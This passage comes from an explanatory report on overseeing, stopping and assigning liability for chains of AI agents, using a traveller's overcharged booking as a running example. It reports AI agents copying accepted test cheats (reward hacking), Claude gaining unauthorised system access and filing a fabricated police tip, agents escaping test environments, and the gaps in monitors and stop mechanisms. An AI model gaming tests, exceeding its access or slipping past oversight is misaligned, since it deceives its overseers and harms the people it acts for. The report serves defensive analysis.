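Approved by Ana:   no
Can be undone:     only by refund
```

Ordinary software should fill in these lines from the log and link to the original messages. If B's language model wrote the summary, it could omit the limit, as it did in the request.

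Handoffs need checking even when the task succeeds. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) points out that a system can return a correct, harmless answer after an agent has opened data it had no right to, or passed information to the wrong agent. If B had found a seat for €290 but sent Ana's email about a hospital appointment to the payment firm, the ticket and receipt would still look correct.

There is some evidence that people engage more with a whole, readable plan than with single steps. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. But people may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the gap doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch.

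### Maps of which agents talk to which

A reviewer can monitor agents with a map that shows each agent as a point and each pair that exchanges messages as two points joined by a line. Unlike a list of requests, which shows one handoff at a time, the map lets the reviewer see when an agent contacts an unfamiliar partner or when one agent's output reaches dozens of others. With 200 agents there are 19,900 possible pairs (200 × 199 / 2), far too many to check separately, but software can compare today's map with last week's and mark the new lines.

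Microsoft says its management service Agent 365 includes a visual display of agent interactions. Microsoft (2026) announced that its security product Defender would also map each agent's context, starting in June.

Such a map usually ends at the company's boundary. The travel company could see lines from A to B and from B to C, but not where C sent the payment details next. Agents can also be connected through shared files and calendars, which appear on the map only if the software counts reading a file as communication. A line shows only that two agents exchanged something, so a reviewer who wants to know whether B passed on the limit still has to read the message.

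### Software that watches agents

Companies increasingly use software for the first round of checks. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes it as common for one language model to review another's actions, its written reasoning or both. Some monitors can act immediately. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that looks for models trying to leave a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

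On 19 October 2026, Microsoft announced a broader version for companies called Guardian Agents, which are AI agents that watch other agents. Abdo (2026) presented them as part of Project Perception, Microsoft's AI security system, in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*. Abdo, who runs Microsoft's identity and network access business, treats a company's agents as insiders because, like employees, they have legitimate access and can misuse it or make mistakes.

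Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026) explains how the parts fit together:

1. The system collects signals from logins, data, devices, networks and cloud services, and continuously estimates each agent's risk. The risk would rise, for example, if an expenses agent read a planted instruction in an outside document and tried to do something unrelated to expenses.
2. A Guardian Agent investigates why the risk changed and examines the evidence.
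3. It recommends a restriction or applies one. It might let the agent keep reading data but not change any, or require a person's approval for important actions.
4. In serious cases, the system can isolate the agent or halt it.

People set the policies and approval conditions and keep control of important decisions. Microsoft argues that security staff couldn't review every alert once a company has thousands or hundreds of thousands of agents, and the figures above make that hard to dispute. But a Guardian Agent would notice B's mistake only if the signals it received included the customer's limit.

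Checking the Guardian Agents themselves is a harder problem. Infobae's *Lamentablemente, los modelos más avanzados no son confiables* (2026) reports that Microsoft's head of security, Hayete Gallot, wrote that even the most advanced models can't be trusted, whatever their origin. That warning must also apply to the models inside Guardian Agents. Microsoft's answer is to put the controls outside the model, "where the model cannot bypass or tamper with them", according to Abdo, quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'*. Fixed rules could limit a Guardian Agent too, for instance by letting it reduce another agent's permissions but never extend them.

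A second monitor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, only 1% of those actions get past both. If they use the same model and miss the same things, the second may add almost nothing.

Watchers also raise false alarms, and a person may have to review each one. Nian and colleagues measured a false alarm rate of 1.2% for their tool Aegis. At that rate, the travel company's 6,000 actions an hour would produce about 72 false alarms, enough to occupy more than one full-time reviewer.

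Companies can test watchers with planted errors too, preferably with help from outsiders. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the check, Apollo tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so the miss rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

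Comparable results for Guardian Agents would be useful, because Microsoft sells both Guardian Agents and many of the agents they monitor. Infobae notes that Microsoft also invests in OpenAI and Anthropic while hoping that companies will buy its controls instead of relying on those two companies' own. The United Nations University points out that Project Perception's preview release lets organisations test Microsoft's promises in real environments, and wants them to judge the project's effectiveness, cost and governance on that evidence.

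Monitoring may get harder even if the tools improve. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening.

### How cheating spreads between agents

A company may test every agent carefully and still miss behaviour that appears only when agents see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round in which it submitted work. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing their design and analysis before collecting the data.

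The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. They were instructed not to bypass the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it. A cheating agent wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the test expected. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a system exploits a flaw in how its work is graded.

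When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file of everyone's earlier submissions, each marked "accepted" or "rejected" by an automatic check. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some agents cheated without seeing an example. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty file cheated when Vaid removed the sentence.

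Vaid tested what drove the copying by showing agents the same cheat and changing only the accompanying record. Agents copied the cheat most often when it was marked as accepted, which suggests that they treated acceptance as permission. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Most agents still copied a cheat marked as rejected, presumably because it showed them a way past a test that no honest solution could pass.

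A reviewer that checks submissions one by one can reject nearly every cheat and still not stop other agents from learning from them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it (34%) cheated.

Agents could also carry the habit of cheating over to a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% versus 32%).

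Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw six neighbours' previous work without labels. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The gap may partly reflect problems that tempted whole neighbourhoods, so the experiments that changed only the record are better evidence of cause. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

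Warnings worked best when they came early. When an honest agent posted in the team chat that the test was faulty and cheating was forbidden, 20% of agents cheated after seeing an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% after seeing one already marked as accepted. In the networks, cheating was at 12% after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30% without them.

Tests of single agents would miss all this because they examine the model by itself. The model and the rule against cheating were the same for solitary agents and teams, but agents in teams could also read their teammates' work and the sentence about acceptance. A developer who tested an agent alone would have measured 7% and had no reason to expect 94%. Someone who read each agent's logs separately would find many individual cheats, but would have to compare them across the team to see that they followed from one accepted submission.

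The results don't apply equally to all models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid tested only programming tasks with a faulty test and planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in companies.

Still, something similar could happen at the travel company. B might always repeat customers' limits when tested alone, then drop them after reading a shared record that shows other agents dropping them and the payments going through. Vaid recommends testing agents while they can see other agents' graded work, and marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests. It is still unknown whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record would stop the cheating from spreading.

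### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

People who review an agent's actions afterwards don't have to decide within a minute, but they do have to look at the right records. In July 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search missed a set of relevant transcripts that contained a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found more than six months after it happened.

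*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found no further cases as serious as the four. One person spending a minute on each of the 9.2 million would have needed about 85 years of full-time work, so a review of this size depends on software. In this case, that software was Claude, a model from the same family as the ones under investigation.

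Another incident from July came to light only in the autumn. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around access restrictions or exploited a software flaw. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude filled in the public tip form. Claude wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect. It left the optional name and contact fields blank and submitted the form on 18 July.

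The police system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the department's Real-Time Crime Center. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days later. The company considers the real-world impact of the incidents minimal and thinks Claude was producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone. The police acknowledged that their safeguards had limited the effect but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

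Both positions are reasonable. The tip did little damage only because of a spam filter that Anthropic didn't control. If a detective had followed it up, 72 days would have been far too long. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which prevents such submissions without relying on anyone to notice them.

Requiring approval before each form submission could also have stopped the tip, if the reviewer was still reading the requests. A later check of whether Claude had followed its instructions might have found nothing wrong, because the instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms.

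## How agents are stopped and their actions undone

Suppose Ana is following A's progress. One second after B has asked C for the payment, she sees the €480 price and clicks "Stop". Depending on how her laptop's vendor designed the button, it might suspend A, shut it down or take away its access to her travel account. None of these returns her money if C has already charged the card.

### Five ways to intervene

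| Intervention | Effect | Who can use it | Where its reach ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent keeps its place in the task and waits | Ana for A; each company for its own agent | Other agents carry on |
| Cancel a task | One party asks an agent to abandon a particular job | Ana through A, A with B, B with C | The receiving agent may be unable to comply |
| End the process | The operating system shuts the program down | Ana or the platform vendor for A; the travel company for B; the payment firm for C | Work on other machines continues |
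| Withdraw authority | A credential stops working | Ana or the deployer, through whoever issued it; the payment firm can also refuse B's requests | Services that don't check, and requests they have already accepted |
| Reverse the effect | A refund, a restored file | The travel company and payment firm for the money; Ana for files she has backed up | Anything nobody can take back |

Ana may need several of these, and the order matters. If she ends A's process first, A can no longer ask B to cancel. It would be safer for the laptop to keep A from starting anything new, have A send the cancellation, and then end A's process.

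A company can also withdraw an agent's authority without stopping the program. For example, Microsoft's Conditional Access policies can block an agent's identity from reaching the company's resources.

### Pauses that let actions through

Even on a single machine, a paused agent may keep acting. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI and frameworks from OpenAI and Microsoft. The tests used small programs without a language model, so any failure came from the framework.

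Five of the six frameworks can ask for a person's approval before an action. In all five, the request paused only its own branch of the work. If A asked Ana to approve the payment and emailed her hotel in parallel, the email could go out before she decided. If she then rejected the payment, the hotel would still expect her on Thursday.

Cancellation and time limits had similar gaps. A tool running in a separate thread could complete its action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. When a paused LangGraph run resumed, it restarted the interrupted step, so an action the step had taken before the pause happened twice, which for a payment would mean a second charge.

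Khan then connected real models. An action got through during a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, including every run in which a model planned the two actions in parallel. In a separate measurement, models made such plans in up to 14% of cases, depending on the model and task. On a more realistic customer-service test, the models made their changes one after another, so the flaw was present but had no effect.

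Khan's repair puts a gate outside the framework, and every action must pass through that gate. It holds actions during a pause, discards rejected ones, detects repeats and blocks everything after a cancellation. In the tests, it added about one millisecond per change and blocked every failure, as long as no action could bypass it. Such a gate on Ana's laptop could make pausing A reliable, but it would have no control over C.

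### What A2A's cancel operation requires

To stop B, A sends it a cancellation request with the task's ID. A has the ID because B paused earlier to ask which flight to book. Without that pause, A might not have the ID yet, because, as Ghumare explains, the call that sends a message doesn't return by default until the task finishes or pauses. To get the ID sooner, A would have to request an immediate reply at the start or look the task up in B's list.

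Under the A2A specification, B has to try to cancel the task and return its updated state, but "success is not guaranteed". If the task has already finished, B returns an error. The description of the operation doesn't require B to cancel work it has passed to C, release the seat or arrange a refund.

Suppliers promise little about what happens when a caller cancels a task. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for its cancel operation, says the caller should expect no more updates about the task if the agent supports cancellation. An agent that sends no updates may still be working. Agno, which makes software for running agents, doesn't support cancellation for what it calls "RemoteAgent" targets, according to its *Cancel Agent Task*.

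What Ana's click achieves therefore depends on how far the payment has got:

- If B hasn't sent the request to C, B can drop it and nobody charges her.
- If the request is waiting in C's queue, B has to send C a cancellation of its own, and C has to act on it before the charge runs.
- If C has passed the charge to the card network, cancelling comes too late and she needs a refund.

Ana's payment is already in progress, so she is probably in the third situation. B could correctly mark its task as "cancelled" even though €480 still left her account.

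*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a similar failure. Someone receives confirmation that a cancellation succeeded, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. All three signs of a successful stop are accurate, but a queue elsewhere has already accepted a message, and another worker uses it to turn a reservation into a finished action.

One proposal is to put a *fence* at every service that can carry out a final action. From a certain point on, the service refuses anything that relies on the withdrawn authority and accounts for what it accepted before. In tests, an already scheduled action still went through after cancellation alone, and also after authority was withdrawn without a fence. When authority was withdrawn and a fence was in place, the service rejected the action. The test set has only 17 cases and involves no real outside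 providers, so it shows that the method can work but not how companies' systems would behave.

Zhu and Wang also allow three answers to whether everything has stopped: yes, no and impossible to tell. A service that provides no evidence can't contribute to a "yes", however long the caller waits. Ana's laptop can't observe what happens inside B or C, so until C confirms, it should display something like "A has stopped; payment status unknown".

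Zhu and Wang's method would end only the work that depends on Ana's permission. Shutting down C altogether would be wrong, because C is probably handling other customers' payments too.

### Sub-agents that keep running

A may have started other agents, such as one that checks fares every half hour. Ending A doesn't necessarily end them, since most operating systems let a program outlive the one that started it. In the OpenClaw experiment described earlier, simple monitoring requests left background processes running indefinitely. A forgotten fare checker with access to Ana's card could find a seat for €290 the next day and book that as well.

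The most direct remedy is for each agent to pass a stop signal to the agents it started. *Quine* (2026) presents a design in which every agent is an ordinary operating system process, so a parent can monitor its children with signals and job control, the existing tools for managing programs. However, the children won't receive the stop signal if their parent crashes before passing it on, and a local signal doesn't reach a sub-agent on a remote server.

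A time limit stops an agent even if no stop signal reaches it. In *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small models, a sub-agent gets half its parent's time by default. If an agent had an hour, its sub-agent would have 30 minutes and the next generation 15. Alternatively, a sub-agent can depend on a credential that its parent has to keep renewing, so that it loses access soon after the parent disappears. But a useful long job also ends if the connection between them fails.

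Caps on sub-agents limit how many agents there are to stop. *EffGen* allows at most five sub-agents at once by default. If such a cap applied to each agent separately and every sub-agent could start five more, three generations would produce 155 sub-agents (5 + 25 + 125). A cap therefore has to cover all the generations together or come with a limit on their depth. *AgentCap* (2026), a system for controlling agents' permissions, puts the depth limit in the token. Each delegation must lower the remaining depth, and an agent at zero can't delegate any further. Spending and computing time need a shared limit too, or five sub-agents could each use up the full allowance.

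### How long a withdrawn permission keeps working

Suppose A's access token lasts 10 minutes and the travel company checks only whether it has expired. If Ana withdraws her permission just after A receives the token, A can go on acting for almost the full 10 minutes. With a token lifetime of T minutes, a withdrawal t minutes after issue and r actions per minute, the number of actions still possible is

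r × (T − t)

At five actions a minute, that is up to 5 × 10 = 50 actions. If she withdraws permission at a random moment, the average is 25. A shorter lifetime reduces the exposure but makes the agent renew its token more often:

| Token lifetime | Most actions after withdrawal | Renewals per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5 | 60 |
| 5 minutes | 25 | 12 |
| 10 minutes | 50 | 6 |
| 60 minutes | 300 | 1 |

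*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) gives five minutes as an example of a short token lifetime and notes that renewals slow the agent down. Fifty actions may be harmless if agent A is only comparing fares, but even one action that charges €480 is too many.

Delegation can lengthen the time that access continues after a user withdraws permission. If each of three companies issued a fresh 10-minute token based on the previous one, without checking whether Ana had withdrawn her permission, the last token could expire almost half an hour after the withdrawal. *AgentCap* prevents this by requiring that a delegated token expire no later than its parent.

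The alternative is to check for withdrawal before every action. *AgentCap*'s gateway does this, and also checks how many calls remain and whether the right agent is presenting the token. Ana's decision would then take effect at the next action after the gateway learned of it.

If the gateway has to ask another server and each check takes 50 milliseconds, five actions a minute would add a quarter of a second of delay, which is negligible next to the seconds a language model takes to respond. Availability is a bigger problem. A checking service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. During that time, the travel company must either stop its agents or let them act unchecked. If an action needs separate checks at three companies and their outages don't overlap, the total downtime rises to about two hours and ten minutes.

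A sensible compromise is to check with the issuer before every payment or deletion, and to rely on the token's expiry for reading. If the service is down, payments wait while searches continue. Tokens can also be limited to a fixed number of operations, which South recommends because it limits the damage even if a token is revoked late. For example, a token valid for one charge of up to €300 can't be used for a second, however long it lasts.

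Revoking access along a chain of delegation is harder than revoking one token, especially if agents can narrow tokens and pass them on without contacting the issuer. South calls this problem largely unsolved. The Shared Signals Framework, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, lets companies notify one another of security events almost at once, but every company in the chain has to implement it. Revocation can be simpler within a single system. *ResidualAuth* (2026) cites Vault, a widely used program for managing credentials, in which revoking a parent token normally revokes its children. "Orphan" tokens have no parent, so they are not revoked this way.

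Expiry times are also a poor way to decide when an agent should lose its authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a token can still be valid after the task is complete, or expire halfway through it. Asking the user to renew permission too often causes fatigue and leads people to choose "remember my approval", which restores the long-lived permission that short-lived tokens were meant to avoid. It would be better for A's permission to end when the rebooking ends.

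### Refunds, backups and actions nobody can reverse

An action is easiest to undo before it is complete. A can leave an email in the outbox for a minute, move a file to the recycle bin, or edit a copy of a document for Ana to accept. With card payments, a payment firm can often reserve an amount first and collect it later. If C only reserved the €480, A could compare it with the €300 limit and ask B to release it. This works only if a person or program makes the comparison before the money is collected.

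After the charge, Ana can undo it only if the travel company or the payment firm cooperates. Reid and colleagues call this "cross-boundary irreversibility". Once an action has committed another organisation, the organisation that started it can't reverse it alone and must rely on goodwill, a contract's dispute procedure or the law. These remedies depend on people, so they take longer than the few seconds the agents needed to act.

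Files and databases are easier to restore if there is a copy the agent can't reach. Reid and colleagues mention a Replit coding agent that deleted a live production database, and an agent with that much access could delete a backup too. Restoring an old copy also erases every change made since. If the travel company reset its booking database to its state before B's mistake, it would lose other customers' bookings as well as Ana's. It should make a new entry that cancels the wrong booking and leaves the rest alone.

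Some actions can't be undone. If A's email about Ana's hospital appointment has reached the payment firm, the firm can promise to delete it, but an employee who has read it will still know about the appointment. If another passenger has bought the seat Ana gave up, a refund won't get it back for her. A deleted file can't be restored without a backup. If someone has published her password, changing it won't undo what a stranger has already done with it.

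### When stopping makes things worse

Stopping an agent mid-task can do more damage than letting it finish. If B gives up Ana's old seat before it pays for the new one, a stop between the two steps leaves her with no seat, which she may consider worse than losing €180.

Developers can reduce this risk by choosing a safer order, in this case reserving the new seat before giving up the old one. They can also mark points where a task can stop safely, and offer both "stop after this step" and "stop now". After a halt, the agent or a person needs a list of completed steps, because an agent that starts over might pay twice.

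The gentler option suits an agent that is doing the wrong thing by mistake. If someone has taken control of A through a planted instruction, each extra step could send out more of Ana's data, so it is better to stop A immediately, even if that leaves a booking half-finished. Reviewers who handle many agents need to agree in advance on when to use each option, since they won't have time to study the task when an alarm goes off.

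### Stops imposed from outside the agent

Ana can stop an agent, and a company can halt its own, but a platform vendor can stop an agent on many machines at once. Microsoft, for instance, requires agents on Windows to carry a trusted signature, partly so that it can block harmful ones. If a faulty update made A ignore spending limits on thousands of laptops, the vendor could block it much faster than thousands of users could click "Stop".

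Hardware can also stop agents. NVIDIA (2026) introduced its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026, after several leading AI developers reported that agents broke out of test environments. The platform's main parts are OpenShell and Sentry. OpenShell is open-source software that runs an agent in an isolated environment and limits its access to files, networks and other resources. Sentry is a watchdog that runs on a separate processor, the BlueField-4, which the agent can't reach.

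In NVIDIA's server design, this processor sits on the only path between the agent and its language model, so Sentry can inspect requests and responses, and the agent can't bypass it. An agent that loses contact with its model can't plan another step. According to NVIDIA, Sentry can quarantine and stop an agent "in milliseconds" if it tries to leave its software boundary, though HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* found few details on what this involves.

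Intervening quickly would not have helped Ana much. If C is allowed to make payments, a €480 charge doesn't cross its software boundary, so nothing would trigger Sentry unless someone had given it the €300 limit as a rule. Sentry also can't recall a request that has already reached the card network.

The hardware stop also does not cover most agents. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) describes Sentry as part of a reference design that requires supported hardware, and HotHardware reports that Sentry is available only on NVIDIA's own servers. Sentry might be able to stop A if A's model ran on these servers in a data centre, but not if the model ran on the laptop. OpenShell has spread more easily because it also works on other companies' processors. On 1 December, NVIDIA named IBM, Databricks and Palantir among OpenShell's adopters.

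### Who should hold the switch

A switch that can stop millions of agents also gives power to whoever controls it. A platform vendor could use it against a competitor's agent and call this a safety measure. A government could order the vendor to turn off agents that journalists or opposition groups use. Someone who broke into the system could also turn agents off, and a mistake could do damage by abruptly stopping thousands of tasks halfway.

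Commercial rivalry makes it hard to agree on a single holder. Over 100 organisations, including Microsoft and Anthropic, are working with NVIDIA's platform, but HotHardware didn't find AMD, Google, Intel, OpenAI or Meta among them. It attributes their absence to competition over AI chips. That is a guess, but a reasonable one, because few companies would want a rival's hardware to control when their agents may run.

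NVIDIA divides responsibility among AI developers, hardware makers and the companies that use agents. Because OpenShell is open source, a company can also examine the software and run it under its own rules. This arrangement is better than having one switch for everything, but a company that buys the whole system still has to trust NVIDIA's hardware.

The objection is much weaker against switches that control only the holder's own service. A payment firm already decides which charges to accept, and letting it refuse B's requests gives it no power over what A does elsewhere. A vendor's switch is easiest to justify when it blocks one faulty version of an agent on many machines, because nobody else can act fast enough. The block could expire after a few days unless the vendor published its reasons and renewed it, and an independent body could hear complaints from the agent's developer.

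Ana would still need her own stop button. The vendor can't tell from a distance that €480 is too much for her, and its interests may differ from hers when the agent she wants to stop is one of its own products.

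## Which person or company is liable

Ana can't sue A, B or C for her €180, because an agent owns nothing and can't be a party in court. Under current law, only people and organisations can owe her money. In 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees, because its chatbot had misinformed him about bereavement fares. The chatbot had written that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days, but another page on the airline's website ruled out applying after the trip. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had written. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called that "a remarkable submission".

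The decision doesn't bind other courts, but California has since put a similar idea into law. AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. If Ana sued all three companies in California, each could argue that the other two were at fault, but couldn't defend itself by saying that its agent had acted autonomously.

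### Five legal routes to €180

Suppose Ana lives in an EU country, and the logs show that A sent the €300 limit to B, which left it out of its request to C. Her chances depend on which body of law she relies on:

| Body of law | Who would probably bear the €180 | What must be proved |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The travel company | The limit reached B before the booking, and Ana never agreed to more |
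| Agency, by analogy | The travel company | A had authority only up to €300, and B knew or should have known |
| Negligence | Ana, in many countries | A duty to protect her from purely financial loss, a breach of it, and causation |
| Product liability | Ana | No proof would help, because the EU rules don't cover an overcharge |
| Payment law | Her bank at first, then probably the travel company | The bank must prove that she authorised €480; or Ana must prove that she approved no exact amount and couldn't reasonably have expected so much |

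### Contract: could B know of A's limit?

Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that 49 US states have adopted, lets two programs form a binding contract even if nobody reviewed their actions or the resulting terms. The act also lets people avoid the effects of some mistakes, such as a typing error on a website that offered no chance to correct it. But that rule covers errors by an individual dealing with someone else's program, and it isn't obvious that A's error counts as Ana's.

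The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 that includes rules for attributing an automated system's actions to a person. It is a template, so it binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under these rules, the parties can agree on a procedure for attribution. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. According to the guide that UNCITRAL (2025) published with the text, judges should look for the person with the strongest link to the action, considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

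A's actions are probably attributable to Ana. The vendor controls most of A's settings, but Ana gave A the task and wanted the trip. She can't avoid attribution just because the result surprised her. The Model Law doesn't affect any claim she has against the vendor.

An optional article, intended for countries that want a specific rule on unexpected actions, would help her more. It prevents the other party from relying on an automated action if two conditions are met:

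- The person to whom the action belongs could not reasonably have expected it.
- The other party knew, or ought to have known, that this person didn't expect it.

Whether Ana meets the second condition depends on what A sent to B:

- *A sent the limit.* The travel company should have known that Ana didn't expect to pay €480. She may not even need the special rule. If B never mentioned the higher price before the receipt arrived, she can argue that the two sides never agreed on it.
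- *A left the limit out.* B had no reason to suspect that €480 was too much, so Ana would normally be bound. If the usual fare was €300 and B charged €4,800, the amount itself should have raised doubts.
- *B read €300 as the fare before taxes.* A's message asked for "at most 300 euros in total", which leaves little room for that reading. EU rules also require companies selling flights to show a final price that includes unavoidable taxes and fees.
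- *Someone planted an instruction that A followed.* The action still belongs to Ana, but the optional article also covers interference by third parties. The outcome again depends on what the travel company knew or should have known.
- *Ana approved €480 without reading it.* She would normally be bound, because the dialogue box showed the price.

It isn't obvious what it means for a company to "know" something that only its software received. UNCITRAL considered a rule on this and left the matter to judges. One suggestion was to infer a party's state of mind from how it designed the system and the circumstances in which it deployed the system. That seems sensible because otherwise the travel company could avoid knowledge by programming B to discard customers' limits. A limit in plain text should therefore count as much as one in a structured field.

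The parties can also agree on different rules. The travel company's terms might require customers to accept whatever their agents agree to, though EU law on unfair contract terms limits what the company can impose on consumers. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for dealings between businesses, but the European Law Institute has not yet approved them. In 2025, the institute adopted separate model rules for digital assistants that consumers use.

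### Agency and negligence

If A were a human travel agent, the law of agency would cover this dispute. An agent with permission to spend €300 can't normally commit the client to €480. The exception is *apparent authority*, which arises when the client has given the other side reason to believe the agent may spend more. If B had received the €300 limit, the travel company could hardly claim to have believed that A was allowed to exceed it.

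Courts can't simply apply these rules to software. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The analogy between human and software agents also fails when the agent is at fault. A human agent who exceeds their authority may have to compensate the client or the other party, but agent A has nothing to pay with, so Ana would need a separate claim against its vendor.

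In a negligence claim, Ana would have to show that a company owed her a duty of care, failed to meet it and caused her loss. The duty is the main problem. Many legal systems allow such claims for injuries and damaged property but are much more reluctant if someone has only lost money. Moffatt won because the law makes an exception for careless statements. The airline had a duty to take reasonable care that the information it gave its customer was accurate, and Moffatt had relied on that information. Ana could use the same argument if B had falsely stated that the total was €290, but a limit missing from B's message to C isn't a statement she relied on.

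Breach may be easier to prove. Shapira and colleagues place their OpenClaw agents at level 2 on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. The agents could carry out defined tasks such as sending an email, but couldn't reliably recognise when a task exceeded their abilities. A company that let a similar agent make payments without an outside check would struggle to argue that an overcharge was unforeseeable.

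Negligence law can also deal with some harms that have no single cause, such as the payment described earlier, which any two of the three checking agents could approve. In an almost identical case in the American Law Institute's summary of the law on physical harm, three people carelessly lean on a parked car and it rolls off a mountain, although the weight of any two would have been enough. The institute treats each person as a cause. A court could apply the same reasoning to three companies with one checker each, but Ana would still have to show that each company was careless and owed her a duty.

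### Payment law

Ana's quickest route to a refund is probably through the bank that issued her card. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If the bank claims she authorised the payment, it must prove it, and a record showing that someone used her card isn't necessarily enough. She must report the problem without undue delay and within 13 months.

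Whether she authorised €480 is debatable. She allowed A to use her card, but only up to €300. A signed mandate with that limit would make her case much stronger. Without one, the bank might argue that she had given her card details to a program and accepted the risk.

If the seller started the payment, the same directive lets her claim a refund even if the payment was authorised, provided she never approved an exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected. The bank can ask her to prove both points. She has eight weeks to claim, and the refund covers the whole €480, although she may still owe the travel company for the seat.

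This second option is useful for payments with a stored card. When a customer pays online, the bank often asks her to confirm the amount and the recipient, which would have shown Ana the €480. The bank can skip that step if the travel company starts a later charge itself.

Customers may have less protection elsewhere. US law caps a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but a use doesn't count as unauthorised if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. A bank could argue that a cardholder who connects an agent to her card has given it that authority. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses their AI agents cause. If other banks follow, customers with such losses will depend much more on their contracts with sellers and software vendors.

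### What the new EU product rules cover

Under product liability, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends this to software, including AI systems, whether it runs on a laptop or as an online service. The developer counts as the manufacturer, and so does a company that sells another firm's software under its own name. If the travel company bought B from a supplier and put its own brand on it, both companies could be liable for a defect.

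None of this gets Ana her €180, because the directive covers only three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property that people use only for work;
- the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for professional purposes.

A purely financial loss doesn't trigger liability by itself. If A had deleted Ana's family photos while looking for her ticket, she could claim the cost of recovering them, unless she could restore them from a backup for free. If A had sent the email about her hospital appointment to the payment firm, she would have to rely on data protection law, because the directive distinguishes a leak from a loss of data.

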